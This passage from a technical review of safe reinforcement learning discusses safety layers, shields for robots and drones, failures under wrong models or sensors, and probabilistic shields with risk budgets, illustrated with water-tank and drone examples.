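Penalizing the distance between the proposed and corrected actions solved most of the problem. Markgraf and colleagues tested two versions of this penalty for policies trained by differentiating through the correction. One adds the current distance to the policy's training objective, which can push proposals only as far as the edge of the safe set. The other trains an additional critic to predict future distances, which can move proposals into the interior. The critic did better on the balancing and energy tasks, where safe behaviour and good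 performance largely coincide, while the simpler penalty did better in navigation, where the best route runs along the edge of the safe set.

With the better of the two penalties, differentiating through the correction matched or beat the alternative on every task but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Most of that extra time went into differentiating a general-purpose solver. The 2018 formula needs only a few arithmetic operations, so its overhead should be much smaller.

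Training with a correction can still help. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found that including a safety filter in training led to better performance than adding it afterwards, both in simulations and on a real miniature drone. *CALOS* (2026) reports a benefit that remained after the researchers switched the layer off. Quadrotor policies trained with it strayed about 0.06 metres from one test path and 0.04 from another, compared with about 0.16 on both for ordinary PPO. These figures measure tracking accuracy, not how often the quadrotor would have violated a constraint.

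The benefit of training with a safety layer, rather than adding it afterwards, can depend on the amount of training data. Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, trained a simulated drone to imitate an expert controller in narrow mazes. Their layer starts from an action at the centre of the safe set and moves towards the proposed action in ten steps, each of which ends inside the set. With the layer active, no flight in these mazes touched a wall, even before training, when every flight without the layer did. However, the untrained drone never reached its goal. With 10,000 training examples, the drone reached its goal in 102 of 108 flights if it had trained with the layer, and in 60 if the researchers added the layer afterwards. With the full set of about 83,000 examples, it reached its goal in 96 flights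 if it had trained with the layer, and in 102 if they added it afterwards. The gradient through the layer could vanish, so Findeisen and colleagues also had to add a term that compared the proposed action directly with the expert's.

### Ensuring that a safe action exists

Two later methods address the most serious gap in the 2018 formula, which assumes that a feasible action is always available. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kim, Corsi and colleagues check before deployment that the rules permit at least one action in every possible situation. They write the rules in the numerical extension of LTL that Rodríguez and colleagues used. While the robot runs, an optimiser looks for the permitted action closest to the proposed one. If the optimiser runs out of time, the shield uses any permitted action.

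The check can find problems that testing misses. One rule prevented a robot from repeating an action in the same place, to keep it from getting stuck in a loop. With a long memory and a coarse division of the actions, the rule eventually left the robot with no permitted action in 336 of 500 test episodes. A finer division produced no such failure in 500 episodes, but the check showed that failures were still possible.

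Verified rules reduced collisions from 1–4% of runs to zero for four navigation policies, two fully trained and two saved partway through training. Kim and colleagues also tested a policy that could not read its distance sensors and collided in 78% of runs. The shield, which could still read them, reduced this to 1%. The remaining collisions came from obstacles in the gaps between sensor beams. Choosing the closest permitted action instead of an arbitrary one raised this policy's success rate from 47% to 69%. The shield requires a known model of the robot's movement. The researchers added the shield only at test time, not during training. The simulated robot had no momentum and turned and moved by a chosen amount at each step, which makes a safe action much easier to guarantee than for a spaceship.

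In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) handle momentum by ensuring that the system can always reach a small region around a resting state, where a simple controller provably keeps it safe. A separate backup policy learns to reach this region quickly from elsewhere. At every step, the method simulates the backup policy for a fixed time and permits only actions that preserve a safe path to the region. If the system starts in a state from which the backup policy succeeds, that policy's own action always qualifies and respects the actuator limits, so the correction always has a solution.

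The main policy then trains through the correction. In simulation, Yun and colleagues report 100% safety on a lane-keeping task and on a looping manoeuvre by a quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state. The method needs a known, deterministic model of the system's motion, so, unlike the 2018 layer, it cannot start from logs alone.

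## What remains of the guarantee when the specification or the model is wrong, or when some risk is unavoidable?

A shield's guarantee holds only if the specification covers every harm that matters, the sensors report the state correctly, and the abstraction includes everything the real environment can do. If any of these conditions fails, the agent can cause harm even though the shield works as designed.

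### Missing rules and faulty sensors

The rules for the water tank cover the level and the valve but not the temperature, so the shield would do nothing if the heater made the water scalding hot. A designer can add a rule about temperature, but only after thinking of the danger. Even a complete set of rules depends on the system labeling what it observes correctly. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. For example, if a car's camera software classifies a pedestrian as a shadow, the shield lets the car drive on.

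Small measurement errors can also break the guarantee. Suppose the tank's sensor reads 2 litres too low. At a true level of 95 litres it shows 93, so the shield allows the agent to open the valve. Three seconds of full inflow then bring the level to 101 litres, and the tank overflows. A designer who knows how large the error can be can allow for it, here by blocking "open" above a reading of 91.

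The rules can also change while the system is running. A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles only when they come within range of its sensors, and each one adds a rule. Computing a new shield from scratch every time could take too long. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) instead compute a shield for each possible obstacle in advance and combine the relevant ones as the robot moves.

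The combined shield allows only actions that all the separate shields allow. This can leave a state with no allowed action, for instance if avoiding one obstacle requires moving left and avoiding another requires moving right. The algorithm removes such states, then any action that could lead to them, and repeats this until every remaining state has an allowed action. Updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, and recomputing it took up to five times as long.

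A new obstacle might also appear when the robot is already too close to avoid it. Corsi and colleagues prevent this by treating everything beyond sensor range as unsafe, so the robot can always stay within the area it has seen. Their proof covers stationary obstacles, so handling a person who walks into the robot's path would require a different model.

### A tank that fills too fast

Suppose the designer's model of the tank assumes a maximum inflow of 2 litres per second, but the real inflow can reach 3. The shield still allows the agent to open the valve at 93 litres. The valve must then stay open for three seconds, and with no outflow the level rises to 96, 99 and then 102 litres. A shield with the correct inflow figure would have blocked "open" above 90 litres.

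The correctness proof doesn't cover this case, because Alshiekh and colleagues count any departure from the abstraction as a win for the agent. When the level jumps from 93 to 96 litres in one second, the game enters what they call a "paradise state", from which the agent always wins. Every action there counts as safe, so the shield stops blocking actions just when its model is shown to be wrong.

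A jump in the level that the abstraction rules out also proves that the abstraction is wrong, so a designer can use it as an alarm. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a fallback for states outside the winning region, such as braking, landing or taking the safest available action. In the tank, closing the valve after one second would stop the level at 96 litres but break the three-second rule. A fallback is only useful if the alarm comes early enough. A car may already be too close to the cliff when its brakes turn out to be weaker than expected.

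Wider limits in the abstraction would avoid the problem but block more actions, and a designer who doesn't know the true inflow can't tell how wide to make the limits.

### Estimating the model from data

Measurements can replace some of the designer's guesses, but a shield then has to account for statistical error. Suppose a drone flies through a gap ten times without crashing. The observed frequency gives an estimated crash probability of zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 31%. After 1,000 flights without a crash, its upper end would be 0.4%.

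Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields from such intervals. Their algorithm assumes an adversary picks the worst probabilities the intervals allow, and it permits only behaviour that stays within the risk limit even then. All the intervals have to be correct at once, so each must be wider. In a model with 1,000 transitions, an overall confidence of 95% requires 99.995% confidence in each interval, and the upper end of the interval for the ten flights rises from 31% to 65%.

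The researchers tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and *Pac-Man*. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state-action pair, set the overall confidence to 95%, and averaged the results over three random seeds. Shields based on point estimates often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, although their agents often earned high rewards. Shields based on intervals met the required level throughout. Their agents earned less when data were scarce, and in a slippery version of *Pac-Man* the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more data, the agents' rewards approached those earned with a shield based on the exact model.

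Each safety measurement used only 15 evaluation episodes, so one violation changes the result by almost 7 percentage points. The proof is therefore better evidence than the measurements that the interval shields are safe. But the proof assumes that the samples come from the system the shield will protect, and in these experiments they came from a simulator. Collecting the same data with a real drone would mean trying each dangerous action up to 20,000 times.

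The method also requires prior knowledge of the environment, because an outcome that never appears in the data may be impossible or merely rare. The designer has to know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. If that minimum is 1%, and the lower ends of the intervals for the observed outcomes add up to more than 99%, any unobserved outcome would have a probability below 1%, so it can be ruled out.

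### Learning the model during exploration

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* skips the separate round of sampling. The agent starts with a shield based on very rough estimates and collects data as it learns. The algorithm recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The designer must still know which transitions are possible.

A cautious shield can prevent its own improvement, because it blocks actions it has too little data on and so stops the agent from collecting more. The researchers therefore let the agent take a random action, unchecked by the shield, on 5% of steps. When they restricted the random actions to those the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments.

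The learned shields greatly reduced violations in some tasks. In one, the agent earned rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well and had to avoid crashing into it. The final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and in about 4% with the adaptive shield. A shield with the exact model had a similar crash rate, 4.5%, but the agent using it earned more than twice the reward.

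In an aircraft task, 8.3% of episodes with the final policy were unsafe, although the shield's risk limit was 5%. Often no action met the limit, and the shield then allowed the actions closest to the safest one. Assuming the worst probabilities in each interval didn't always help. The agent found a mediocre route early and collected most of its data there, and the shield kept it on that route because the alternatives looked more uncertain.

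The shield also has to look far enough ahead. In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. Shields with a lookahead of 75 steps or less allowed the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, there were no unsafe episodes.

### Why small risks add up

In many environments, every action carries some risk, and a shield that allows no risk has no winning region. Designers instead limit the probability of a violation, usually over a fixed number of steps, because even a tiny risk becomes a near certainty if the agent takes it often enough. A common type of probabilistic shield allows an action if the safest behaviour afterwards would keep the risk within the limit.

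Checking each action separately against a risk limit doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose a drone has to pass four buildings with at most a 20% chance of crashing over the whole flight. At each building, it can fly through a gap with a 10% chance of crashing or take a safe detour. The shield calculates a 10% risk for the gap and none for the detours that could follow, so it allows the gap every time. A drone that takes all four gaps crashes with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

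*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges the problem but still prefers shields that ignore the risks an agent has already taken, because counting those risks restricts the agent for dangers it has survived and is harder to compute. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a single drone in mid-flight. But an operator who flies 1,000 such missions under a 20% limit could lose about 340 drones, when the limit suggests an expected loss of at most about 200.

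In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) divide the limit among the steps. A backup policy learns to minimise the probability of a violation, and the shield allows the agent's action only if switching to the backup policy right after it would keep the risk below that step's share. They prove that the total risk stays within the limit if the shares add up to no more than the limit and the backup policy is safe enough at the start. The designer has to fix the shares in advance, which can leave some of the limit unused. With four equal shares of 5%, the shield would block every gap, even though a drone could take two gaps at a total risk of 19%.

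### Why no probabilistic shield can be both safe and fully permissive

When the specification tolerates no risk, a shield can guarantee safety without ever interfering with a safe policy. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that doing both is impossible in general for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1. The proof uses an environment with five states.

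Suppose the specification allows a violation probability of at most 50%, and chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On either side, the agent can choose a safe action or one that certainly causes a violation. A policy that takes the dangerous action only on the left has a 50% risk, so it meets the specification. A shield that never interferes with safe policies must therefore allow the dangerous action on the left and, by the same argument, on the right. It then also allows a policy that takes the dangerous action on both sides, which always causes a violation.

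A better model or more computing power wouldn't help, because the shield has a record only of what the agent did on the path it took, while the total risk also depends on what the agent would have done on the other side. Heck and colleagues therefore propose shields that give up some permissiveness. One of them starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it rechecks the choices it blocked and allows one in future if even the riskiest policy it would then permit stays within the limit. The update has to wait until the episode ends because, in the example, a shield that updated immediately could allow the dangerous action on whichever side the agent reached, and the total risk would again be 100%.

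The researchers compared this online shield with a common probabilistic shield in a power-management task, in which the agent serves incoming requests before a battery runs out. The common shield blocks an action if it raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a set margin. The greedy agent, which maximised reward without regard to safety, had a risk of 47.9% with no shield. The table shows the risk with each shield and, in brackets, the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

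| Risk limit | Common probabilistic shield | Online shield | Shield that tolerates no risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.9% (100%) | 1.0% (79%) | 0% (77%) |
| 5% | 47.9% (100%) | 4.7% (84%) | 0% (77%) |
| 20% | 47.9% (100%) | 6.2% (87%) | 0% (77%) |

The common shield never intervened, even with a risk limit of 1%. It did better in some other tasks, but Heck and colleagues found that it often behaved either like no shield at all or like one that tolerates no risk. The online shield kept the risk within the limit but was only slightly more permissive than the strictest shield. It also requires an exact model of the environment.

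### Letting the agent divide a risk budget

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids the impossibility result by requiring more information from the agent. The agent starts with a risk budget equal to the limit. With each action, it also declares a budget for each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the states, must not exceed the current budget. No state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from it, so a state in which a violation has occurred needs a budget of 1.

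In the two-sided example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. It can declare a budget of 1 for one side and 0 for the other, which averages 0.5, and may then take the dangerous action only on the side with a budget of 1. It can't declare 1 for both sides, because the average would exceed 0.5.

The budget also solves the problem of the four gaps. The drone starts with a budget of 0.2. If it chooses the first gap, it crashes with probability 0.1, and the crash state needs a budget of 1, so the budget b after a successful flight must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9b ≤ 0.2. The drone therefore keeps at most 0.11, which is enough for a second gap. After that, at most 0.012 remains, which is too little for a third, so the shield blocks the other gaps. The total risk is 19%.

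*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends this method to models with confidence intervals and proves that the resulting shield is "sound and optimal". Every policy that follows the budget rules is safe, and under some conditions the shield allows the agent to match the reward of any safe policy. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which covers only shields that receive nothing beyond the agent's past and present choices. Here the agent also commits in advance to how much risk it would take on each branch, including the one it never reaches.

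The agent has to learn how to divide its budget as well as how to act, which makes its task harder. In the experiments, the researchers chose the budgets by a rule of thumb, so the agent may miss the best division even though the shield would allow it.

*ProSh* (2025) uses risk budgets without a known model, but its guarantee is weaker. The budgets add up only approximately, and they limit the expected discounted cost rather than the probability of a violation. With a discount of 1% per step, a violation after 100 steps counts 37% as much as an immediate one. Goodall and Belardinelli calculate risk without discounting. Their method can also run without a model, but then they prove only that the learned risk estimates converge to the correct values. Safety from the first step of training requires the exact transition probabilities.
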